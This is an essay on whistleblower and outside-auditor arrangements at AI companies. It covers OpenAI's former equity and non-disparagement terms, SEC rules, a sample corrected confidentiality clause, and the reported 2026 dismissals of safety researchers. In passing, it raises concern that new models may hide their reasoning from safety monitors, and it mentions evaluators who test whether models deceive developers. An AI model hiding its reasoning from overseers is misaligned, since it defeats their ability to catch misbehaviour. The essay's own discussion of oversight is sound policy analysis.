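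By 23 May, OpenAI had backed down. In a memo seen by CNBC, it promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce non-disparagement terms. The release from those terms excluded mutual agreements, in which each side promises not to criticise the other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. OpenAI made a weaker commitment on sales of units, telling Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others and that it did not expect this to change.

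The dispute over what Altman knew continued in April 2025, when Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him in a court declaration of lying directly to employees about the extent of his involvement (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if the lawsuit he was supporting succeeded. Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents, but not that he had read the relevant pages.

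### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's reversal in May dealt mainly with equity and criticism. In July 2024, a leaked letter revealed that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about terms that could keep staff from talking to the government. Their lawyers, in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), listed four alleged violations:

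- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep agreements confidential even if the agreements themselves violated securities law.
- Staff had to give up the awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure term, fine the company for each improper contract, and require it to tell past and current staff about their right to report.

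On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman asking for the revised contracts and for the number of employees who had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, with OpenAI's answer to each (Grassley, 2024). The second request was well chosen because it would show whether OpenAI had used the consent rule to block reports. If nobody had asked for permission, however, either staff had nothing to report or the rule could have deterred them.

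An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's policy protected reports to any government agency and that it had voided non-disparagement provisions for "all current and former employees" in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The release itself was narrower and kept mutual agreements in force. Wilson and colleagues reported that the SEC complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, and no outcome has become public since.

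### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had used milder terms. In July 2024, one of its co-founders said the company had never made vested equity depend on a non-disparagement agreement, but had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. It had started to remove them on 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

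OpenAI had threatened to take away pay that its staff had already earned, whereas a worker who refuses a severance agreement loses a payment that the company did not owe. But Anthropic's agreements could require just as much secrecy. An Anthropic co-founder regretted that some had been "unclear" about whether staff could reveal them, and a former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal it. Anthropic later released him from the whole agreement.

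The promise also left former staff to judge what counted as a safety concern. Someone who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its board might not have felt safe relying on the promise. A full written release would have avoided this uncertainty.

### What the law already voids or limits

The SEC (2011) adopted Rule 21F-17 to carry out the whistleblower provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids any action to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The main exception protects certain information from the legal representation of a client, so a company lawyer is less free to disclose information than an engineer. Once an employee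 has contacted SEC staff, the rule also lets the staff talk to that employee without asking the company's lawyers.

The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. Bishop observes in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that its opening words, "no person", could seemingly cover anyone. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it does not protect a report to California's attorney general.

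The SEC has enforced the rule even against contracts that only discouraged reports. In the first case over a confidentiality agreement, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* reviews the settlements since 2015, many of which concerned separation agreements. One of the cases most similar to the OpenAI complaint involved BlueLinx, a building products distributor, which paid $265,000 in 2016 over severance agreements that required staff to notify its legal department before disclosing confidential information and to waive whistleblower awards. Penalties of that size would be negligible for OpenAI, which was worth $80 billion in May 2024, but J.P. Morgan Securities paid a much larger penalty of $18 million in 2024 over agreements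 with its clients.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a different kind of disclosure. Its immunity, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, means that a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret if they meet all these conditions:

- They disclose it in confidence.
- They disclose it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
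- Their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

People can also use trade secrets in court documents filed under seal, including in a retaliation lawsuit. The immunity covers contractors and consultants, but it doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material.

Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement that governs confidential information, or cite in it a policy document on reporting suspected violations. If they don't, they can still sue the employee over trade secrets but cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) or attorney's fees.

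The immunity has gaps that matter for AI safety. It doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it apparently doesn't cover reports to the European AI Office, since the statute names only American levels of government. National Law Review's *NDA Alert* adds that the immunity apparently doesn't extend to claims outside trade-secret law, such as breach of an employee's fiduciary duty. A company might therefore still sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement, although a court could refuse to enforce it against someone who reported a crime. The immunity also doesn't stop the company from firing that person. SB 53 partly fills these gaps by banning contracts that silence covered employees, and the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would prevent workers from waiving its protections.

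### A defective clause and a corrected one

The following clause contains every term described above:

> Employee will keep all information about the Company confidential, will not disparage the Company to any third party, and will not reveal that this clause exists. Employee will obtain the Legal Department's consent before contacting any government agency and waives any resulting award. If Employee breaches this clause or refuses to sign an exit agreement, the Company may cancel Employee's vested equity. A private arbitrator will decide all disputes.

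A corrected version has to be longer, because it must state its exceptions. A lawyer would still need to adapt it to local law.

> 1. Employee will keep Confidential Information secret, except as this clause or the law allows.
> 2. Employee may report a suspected violation of law, a suspected breach of the Company's safety framework, or a danger to public health or safety to (a) any government authority in any country, (b) a lawyer, or (c) an outside auditor that the Company has engaged to examine its safety or compliance. Employee need not notify the Company or get its consent, and may keep any award.
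> 3. A report may include Confidential Information that Employee reasonably believes the recipient needs. Employee will not hand over model weights, access credentials or details that would help someone break into the Company's systems, but may describe them and explain where to find them. This paragraph does not limit any disclosure that the law protects.
> 4. Employee may criticise the Company publicly and reveal the terms of this agreement, but may not publish other Confidential Information unless the law allows it.
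> 5. The Company will not retaliate against Employee for anything this clause allows, including by cancelling equity or excluding Employee from a sale of shares. Employee keeps vested equity whether or not Employee signs an exit agreement.
> 6. Employee may bring a retaliation claim in court.
> 7. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), an individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or in a court document filed under seal. The Company attaches the full text.
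> 8. This clause overrides any conflicting term in any agreement between Employee and the Company.

Paragraph 2 lists breaches of the framework and dangers separately because, at some companies, an exception for "violations of law" would cover neither. It includes authorities in any country because neither Rule 21F-17 nor the trade-secret immunity covers reports to the European AI Office. It also removes the consent rule and the award waiver, the two terms most likely to interest the SEC.

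The non-disparagement term is removed entirely. The company doesn't need it to deal with lies, since it can still sue for defamation, and paragraph 4 keeps its confidential information out of the press. Staff can also reveal the agreement, which lets them compare terms and warn each other about unusual ones.

Paragraph 5 mentions sales of shares because OpenAI switched to a threat about them after a former employee resisted its first threat. Paragraph 8 guards against a similar move, in which a company uses an equity plan or exit agreement to take back what the employment contract allows. The company can still send ordinary disputes about pay to arbitration, but paragraph 6 lets a worker who suffers retaliation have her case heard in public.

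A company could use a shorter notice for paragraph 7. Fisher Phillips' *Employers Beware* offers sample wording but warns that no court has tested it, and advises employers who want to eliminate all risk to attach the whole provision.

### Protecting model weights and security details

A company has good reason to keep some secrets strictly confidential. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. Details of an unfixed security flaw could help someone steal the weights.

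Reports seldom need to include trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues argue that the findings of a safety process may not be trade secrets even where the process is, and that whistleblowers who need to reveal a secret can show it to the authorities alone. They add that few whistleblowers are known to have exposed trade secrets. Their organisations campaign for stronger protection, and that record is less reassuring because there have been few AI whistleblowers so far. But their first argument applies well to the researcher's case, where a release form and a description of the empty folder would show that something was wrong without revealing how the model works.

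Reporting is harder when the secret is itself the evidence. Suppose an engineer finds the weights on a poorly protected server. Under paragraph 3, he can tell the regulator which server it is and who has access, and the regulator can inspect it. He doesn't need to copy the weights to prove that he could. The last sentence of paragraph 3 is necessary because an absolute ban might impede a report to the SEC and so violate Rule 21F-17.

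### Testing the clause on three disclosures

If the researcher sends California's attorney general the release form and a description of the folder, she breaches the defective clause by disclosing confidential information, making a derogatory statement and failing to ask for consent. SB 53 would probably defeat the company's claim if she was a covered employee, but she might have to go to court to establish that. The corrected clause allows her to report to either the attorney general or the European AI Office without notifying the company.

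Next, she gives the same evidence to an outside auditor. The defective clause forbids this, and the statutes offer little help because they don't list auditors as recipients. Under the corrected clause, the company has agreed to the disclosure in advance, so it can't sue her for breach of confidence. If it retaliates, she can sue for breach of paragraph 5, but without SB 53's favourable rules of proof. The permission covers only auditors that the company has engaged. Sharing information with other safety organisations, as the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 allegedly did, would need separate permission.

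The corrected clause still restricts what the researcher can tell the press. She can tell a journalist that she left because she thinks the company is careless about testing, which the defective clause would have forbidden. She can't reveal that the company skipped a particular test if that fact is still confidential, unless a law such as the EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects her. If the company's policy allows public disclosure as a last resort, the contract has to allow it too. Paragraph 4 could add: "If an authority has not responded appropriately within three months, Employee may publicly disclose the breach or danger, without technical details that could cause harm."

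A company may reasonably hesitate over that sentence, since a worker could misjudge which details are harmful and nobody could undo the publication.

### Replacing agreements that staff have already signed

New wording in the employment contract doesn't help people who signed the old one, especially those who have left. The company also has to look for similar terms in its other documents, including equity plans, severance agreements, contractor agreements and the forms that witnesses sign in internal investigations. It then has to write to everyone who signed such terms, release them from those terms, and confirm that they will keep their equity and their right to sell it.

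OpenAI's memo of May 2024 did much of this, but it didn't need an exception for mutual agreements, because a company can release a former employee from her promise not to criticise it and still keep its own promise not to criticise her.

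## Setting the terms on which staff talk to outside auditors

A contract can allow staff to talk to an outside auditor without making clear which subjects, apps and people the permission covers. Employees may lose their jobs if they misjudge its limits, and those who are afraid to take that risk will tell the auditor nothing. In October 2026, this uncertainty became the subject of a public dispute at OpenAI.

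### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to help it analyse the logs. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the scope of the inquiry caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

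His colleague Mikita Balesni was in touch with Greenblatt about a different subject. Each had drafted a proposal asking AI companies not to build models that hide their reasoning. Current models write out much of it, and safety staff read it to catch misbehaviour. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it.

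On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which would have made anyone at OpenAI who talked to him a possible source. Greenblatt denies giving the site any confidential information.

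In September, OpenAI's security team called in Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with the suspected leaker on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, around 1 October, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

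They then wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and published the letter on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking to the rest of the safety field. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", in a passage quoted by the AI blogger thezvi. A research leader at OpenAI had already told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

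### Two accounts of the same dismissals

Korbak says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. By his account, nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and he received nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning, over several months, that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

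According to Huo, Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work and says she asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. In September, she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she reported this immediately and didn't share the message's contents.

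OpenAI says its investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which makes it harder to tell what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

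Neither side disputes that Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job, or that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. They disagree about whether any of the three researchers mishandled confidential information, whether the rules were clear, and whether the researchers' safety advocacy contributed to the firings. OpenAI has not disclosed which information it means, who received it, or which policy each researcher allegedly broke. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company's public statement of 9 October gave no reason more specific than "breach of trust". No fuller explanation appears to have become public by the end of November.

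Even thezvi, who is sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence. It could still tell the researchers privately what they had done, although employers are often wary of putting anything in writing to someone who may sue.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but such a fear would be a reasonable response to a rule that nobody has explained.

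### What the companies promised and what they signed

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in embedding outside evaluators with "employee-like access". In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, welcomed the companies' pledges. It warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

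The companies already had some control over evaluators' findings, since METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 used non-public evidence only with the companies' approval. During the autumn negotiations, OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open.

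Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

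About a week later, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will study one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in more detail.

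| Evaluator and company | Team and time | Contact with staff | What the company may withhold | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
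| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Approved staff; before a substantive talk with anyone else, Apollo must involve OpenAI | Material that is technically infeasible to share or raises security or intellectual property concerns | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Anything beyond the agreed material | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

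Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the members of Transluce's team, a condition that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes as incompatible with a truly independent investigation. Vetting people who will handle secrets is reasonable, but a company could also use it to keep out a tough critic. Transluce limits its dependence on OpenAI by accepting no payment beyond computing power, devices and workspace. It will also publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

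Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back.

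For whistleblowers, the scope of the four assessments may matter more than their length. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If the researcher who found the empty results folder worked at OpenAI, she could not be sure that any of these assessors would be free to pursue the skipped test. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices. A company that wants its staff to report noncompliance to an auditor should include compliance with the framework in the auditor's scope.

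### Which subjects are open

A company can list the subjects that staff may discuss with an auditor, or only those they may not. A list of permitted subjects may leave out problems that its writer didn't foresee, and employees then can't raise them. A short list of forbidden subjects leaves everything else open, and Anthropic has taken roughly this approach with METR.

Model architecture, the internal design of a model, is the hardest of Anthropic's exclusions to judge. The company told staff that this information has a high risk of leaking. METR also works inside OpenAI, so one of its researchers could accidentally carry a valuable idea from one competitor to the other. But Balesni and Korbak worried that a new architecture could make a model's reasoning unreadable, and an Anthropic employee with the same worry might not be able to explain it fully to METR.

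The company could let staff describe how a design affects safety without revealing how it works. An engineer could then tell METR that safety staff can read much less of a new model's reasoning than of the old one's. If the auditor needs to understand the cause, one member of its team could read the design documents on the company's premises after agreeing not to work with a competitor for a fixed period. This would slow the audit and limit who can work on it, so it makes sense only for a few real secrets.

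The rules should define legally privileged information more carefully. In the US, attorney-client privilege does not cover the underlying facts. The researcher can therefore tell an auditor that the results folder is empty even if she has also told the company's lawyers, though she should not repeat their advice. The rules should state this explicitly, because staff may assume that anything the legal department has looked at is off limits.

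For cases the terms leave unclear, the company can name someone outside the audited team to answer employees' questions in writing within one working day. An employee who follows the answer should not be punished, even if it later proves wrong. If no answer arrives in time, she should be free to tell the auditor that she is waiting for one. The auditor can then ask about the subject without learning anything confidential from her.

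### Which channels staff may use

Korbak communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, which OpenAI says it had not approved. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they protect the contents of a stolen phone. But they also destroy evidence that could clear an employee the company accuses of leaking, and they keep the company from checking whether a secret got out.

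Slack keeps a record, but an employee who wants to report her manager may fear that the company will read it. That hardly matters for routine questions, but for sensitive reports the company could approve a channel run by the auditor, who would keep the messages until a year after the audit ends. Neither managers nor the security team could open them. If the company suspected a leak, a neutral reviewer could read a particular employee's messages from particular dates.

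Security staff may object that this moves secrets onto somebody else's server. The company can reduce the risk by allowing only text in the channel and keeping documents on its own systems. For example, the researcher would write that a folder is empty and say where it is, and an embedded evaluator could then open the folder from a company laptop.

An approved confidential channel would also give the company less reason to search employees' personal phones. A phone may contain messages to a lawyer or a regulator, so an employee who expects a search may not contact them either. The rules should let the company ask for messages on a personal phone only if the neutral reviewer agrees that they probably contain evidence of a specific breach. The reviewer, not the security team, would then search only for those messages.

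The dismissed researchers say they followed the working norms of the time. When a company introduces new rules on which channels staff may use, it should apply them only to later conversations and tell staff which old practices are no longer allowed.

### Who authorises a conversation

The OpenAI case shows how a seemingly simple permission can become unclear. Greenblatt helped METR with its inquiry, worked for Redwood, had publicly urged an investigation of the attack, and had written a proposal on how companies should design their models. OpenAI may have been willing to let its staff discuss some of these things with him but not others. An employee writing to him about the logs could easily have gone on to discuss the proposal in the same message.

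The company should therefore authorise conversations by person, subject and date. For each audit, it could post a page that names the auditor's team, describes the audit's scope and gives the date the permission ends. Every employee would have standing permission to talk to those people about anything within the scope, except the forbidden subjects. If a team member also campaigns on AI policy, staff would need separate permission to discuss company information with them for their campaigning.

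Standing permission to talk to auditors, with training on what to keep secret, is a better compromise than requiring permission for each conversation. Staff with standing permission will occasionally say too much, and case-by-case permission would protect secrets better because somebody who knows the risks could stop a careless engineer in time. But managers would then learn who wants to speak and what about, and the researcher would have to ask permission from the managers who released the model without the test.

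Employees assigned to work with an auditor need more than this. They speak to the auditor every day, so they have the most chances to make a mistake and are the easiest to accuse. The company should give them a written mandate before the work begins. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could have allowed Korbak to discuss anything relevant to the agreed questions with the three named researchers, through specified channels, until METR published its report. It may have given him such instructions, but none are public. Such a mandate would have given both sides a text to point to when they disagreed.

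Staff also need to know how to talk to safety organisations that have no contract with the company. A company can reasonably require approval before staff share anything confidential with them. The approval should be in writing, with a copy of the version of the document that the employee may share. If OpenAI had a copy of the proposal that it allowed Balesni to give Greenblatt, it could compare that copy with what Greenblatt received.

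### Approaching an auditor unasked and unobserved

Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But this procedure is of little use to an employee who wants to report her manager, because the assessors must first tell the company about her.

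In the detection model, when each employee had a 20% chance of speaking, reducing the number of possible witnesses from ten to three cut the chance of detection from 92% to 62%. An approved list that names only three of the ten would have the same effect if the others stay silent, and a list that names none of them would leave the auditor with only random checks. A company could produce this result without bad intentions by listing the senior staff who know most about its official procedures.

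The company's main argument for the list is that some employees will reveal secrets without realising it, or will misunderstand what they saw. An auditor who hears only one side may waste weeks on a rumour. The company can protect its secrets through training and the list of forbidden subjects. It can correct misunderstandings when the auditor presents a provisional finding, which the auditor can do without revealing the source.

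In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reports. OpenAI had already faced criticism on this point. After its board failed to remove Altman in 2023, an outside investigation reviewed his conduct. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. Without a confidential channel, an investigation can truthfully report that it received no confidential complaints even if employees had concerns.

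If an embedded evaluator has a desk in the company's office, colleagues will notice who stops there. The auditor can hide who made a report by interviewing thirty people over two weeks, including the employee who wrote in and others mostly chosen at random, so that managers can't tell which of them it was. The interviews take a lot of the auditor's time, but even the random ones can be useful. Von Arx told NPR that staff help outside researchers find their blind spots.

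The company should also forbid managers from asking what an employee told the auditor. Company lawyers sometimes want to attend interviews to protect privileged information, and a nervous employee may welcome this. But employees should be able to refuse to have the lawyer present, because the lawyer works for the company. A short written reminder about privilege before the interview would give the company much of the same protection.

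### What the auditor may pass on, and to whom

A rule on what staff may tell an auditor is not much use unless the auditor can use the information. Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong and a published rumour could damage the company and individual managers. A formal attestation also makes the company answerable for a statement that an employee may have made casually.

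The order of these steps matters for the researcher with the empty folder. If Apollo asked OpenAI to attest that the test never took place, OpenAI would know that somebody had talked, and only a few people could have known. Apollo should first look for independent proof, for example by asking for the test results of several models at once. It would need to ask for an attestation only if the records left the matter open, and only after checking with the researcher. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. That would put some pressure on OpenAI, but readers still wouldn't learn that anyone had skipped a test.

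The auditor should also promise not to identify a source to the company without that person's consent. A company may want an exception for serious leaks, since an auditor could otherwise shield someone who is selling secrets. The neutral reviewer could decide such cases, so that the company doesn't learn the name just by alleging a leak.

Redaction can hide a problem even when the auditor keeps editorial control. Anthropic limits redactions to narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, a much wider category because almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce may say publicly if removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain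 its conditions and limits publicly as an essential part of its agreement. This right lets readers distinguish findings the auditor could support from those the company prevented it from supporting, though it doesn't restore the missing evidence.

Companies have a strong interest in how such reports read. When California sued OpenAI in November, a company spokesperson's evidence of its transparency included an independent report that OpenAI had commissioned and published, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI was entitled to mention it, but a judge or journalist who relies on such a report needs to know which questions the company excluded and which passages it removed.

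Transluce's agreement also prevents it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the model with the skipped test had not yet been released, Transluce couldn't publish the researcher's report even if it were correct. Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disagreements over access or redactions there too. This works well for secrets that would be dangerous to publish, but less well if the directors already know about the problem and have chosen to accept it.

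Transluce's published terms do not mention regulators. A better rule would let an auditor tell the relevant authority about a suspected violation of law or an imminent danger, and share nonpublic evidence of it, without the company's approval. Companies may worry that material given to the government will leak, so the auditor could show officials especially sensitive material on the company's premises. The rules should also set a deadline for redaction requests, perhaps 30 days, so that a company can't delay a report until the model it concerns is obsolete.

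### Who reviews an alleged breach

The dismissed researchers say that OpenAI's security team examined their phones and that the company fired them a week later without explaining in writing what they had done. A security team is well qualified to trace a leak but less qualified to judge whether an employee reasonably believed she had permission, and it may report to the executives whom the audit embarrasses.

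The company needs to act quickly, because a real leaker could copy more files while others consider the evidence. On the day it discovers a possible breach, it could suspend the employee's access to the secrets in question but keep paying her. The suspension should end after two weeks unless a reviewer extends it, because managers could otherwise use an open-ended suspension to remove an inconvenient researcher.

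When a company accuses an employee of leaking information, it should tell her in writing within a few days what it thinks she shared, with whom, when, and which rule this broke. If the information is too sensitive to put in a letter, she can read the allegation in the office. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, says the company told him explicitly what it alleged he had done. He disputes that this was the real reason for his dismissal, but because he knew the charge, he could answer it publicly.

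She should then have a chance to respond and to ask the auditor for its record of their conversations. METR might have been able to confirm whether Korbak sent it anything outside the agreed scope. METR declined to comment publicly on the dismissals, but an auditor could give evidence to a confidential review without taking sides in the press.

The reviewer should not belong to the security team or the team under audit, and could be an outside lawyer who does no other work for the company. The penalty should fit the breach. Using an unapproved app to send harmless information might call for a warning, while deliberately giving a competitor the design of a model would justify dismissal. If the company wants to dismiss someone who has been talking to an auditor, a non-executive director should have to approve the decision after reading the evidence and the employee's reply.

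This procedure would take a company perhaps a month and incur some legal fees, and managers may resent having to justify a decision that employment law lets them make without giving a reason. But it would help a company that had dismissed someone fairly. The director could tell staff, without revealing the secret, that they had seen the evidence and that the dismissal had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company should also tell the auditor when it removes one of the auditor's contacts, so that the auditor can ask why and consider whether other staff have stopped talking.

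## Auditing the reporting system itself

Even at a company with a good policy, lawful contracts and clear rules on auditors, staff may report nothing. An auditor who relies on tips has to find out whether staff aren't reporting problems because there are none or because they are afraid to.

Suppose an AI company with 3,000 employees received 12 reports last year, or 0.4 per 100 employees, and knows of no retaliation against the people who made them. Management presents both facts to the auditor as evidence of a healthy culture.

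### Measures and benchmarks

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) has the largest set of comparable figures, covering 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it has a commercial interest in presenting high report numbers as healthy, but it explains how to calculate each measure. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of organisations.

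| Measure | Calculation | Median in 2025 | How a company could improve the figure without improving the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Reports from all channels, divided by employees, times 100 | 1.65 (0.71 to 4.36) | Log trivial questions as reports |
| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports divided by all reports | 55% (30% to 72%) | Log more conversations with managers, which are almost never anonymous |
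| Share substantiated | Reports found wholly or partly correct, divided by those found correct or incorrect | 44% (28% to 62%) | Close unproven cases as "insufficient information", which the formula leaves out |
| Days to close | Median calendar days from report to closure | 28 (16 to 51) | Close a case when it moves to another department |
| Retaliation complaints | Complaints of retaliation divided by all reports | 3.2% | File them as ordinary personnel disputes |

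At 0.4 reports per 100 employees, the example company is in the lowest quarter. How low that is depends on which sources it counted. Organisations that track only their hotline and web form had a median of 1.06, compared with 2.36 for those that also log emails, open-door conversations and other sources. If the 12 reports include every source, the company is in the bottom tenth of the second group.

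These benchmarks fit AI companies poorly. Retail and healthcare provide the most data, and 82% of the reports came from North America. According to NAVEX (2025), organisations with headquarters in Europe received 0.67 reports per 100 employees in 2024, less than half the North American rate. NAVEX also leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports a year. A company with 3,000 employees and nine reports would therefore be excluded, and leaving out such companies makes the typical rate for their size look higher than it is.

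Most of the reports are also about matters other than AI safety. Nearly half concern workplace conduct, such as harassment or incivility, and the catch-all category has included complaints about breakroom snacks and feral cats in the car park. None of NAVEX's 24 types of risk is specific to AI safety. The nearest, product quality and safety, accounts for 0.7% of reports. An AI company could match the median without receiving any reports about its safety framework, so the auditor should count those reports separately.

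The anonymity figure may carry over better, since a second provider, Safecall (2026), found a similar share of 56%. But it is hard to interpret, because a high share can mean that staff are afraid to give their names, and a very low one can mean that they don't believe the channel is anonymous.

Having no retaliation complaints is also normal for a company this small. Such complaints made up 1.2% of all reports in NAVEX's data and 3.2% at the median organisation. At either rate, a company with 12 reports in a year would most likely have no retaliation complaints among them. Investigators substantiate only 16% of retaliation complaints. Retaliation is hard to prove, but investigators may also be reluctant to find against a manager.

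### Few problems or much fear

The number of reports depends on how many people see a problem and what share of them report it. A company would receive 12 reports in a year if 15 employees saw something serious and 80% of them reported it, but also if 240 employees saw something serious and 5% reported it. An auditor can't tell from management's count alone which of these happened.

A low count can have less worrying explanations. Engineers may raise problems openly on Slack and get them fixed, so that nothing enters the log. Staff may also misunderstand what the channel is for. NAVEX found that organisations with very few reports hear relatively more about accounting and much less about workplace conduct, and it questions how they explain the purpose of their systems to staff. At an AI company, staff might think the hotline is for reporting harassment and never consider using it to report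 a skipped safety test.

NAVEX also measures how long people take to report an incident, which is eight days at the median organisation. If the example company's staff usually wait four months, they may be afraid, or they may have tried their managers first.

### What existing standards ask

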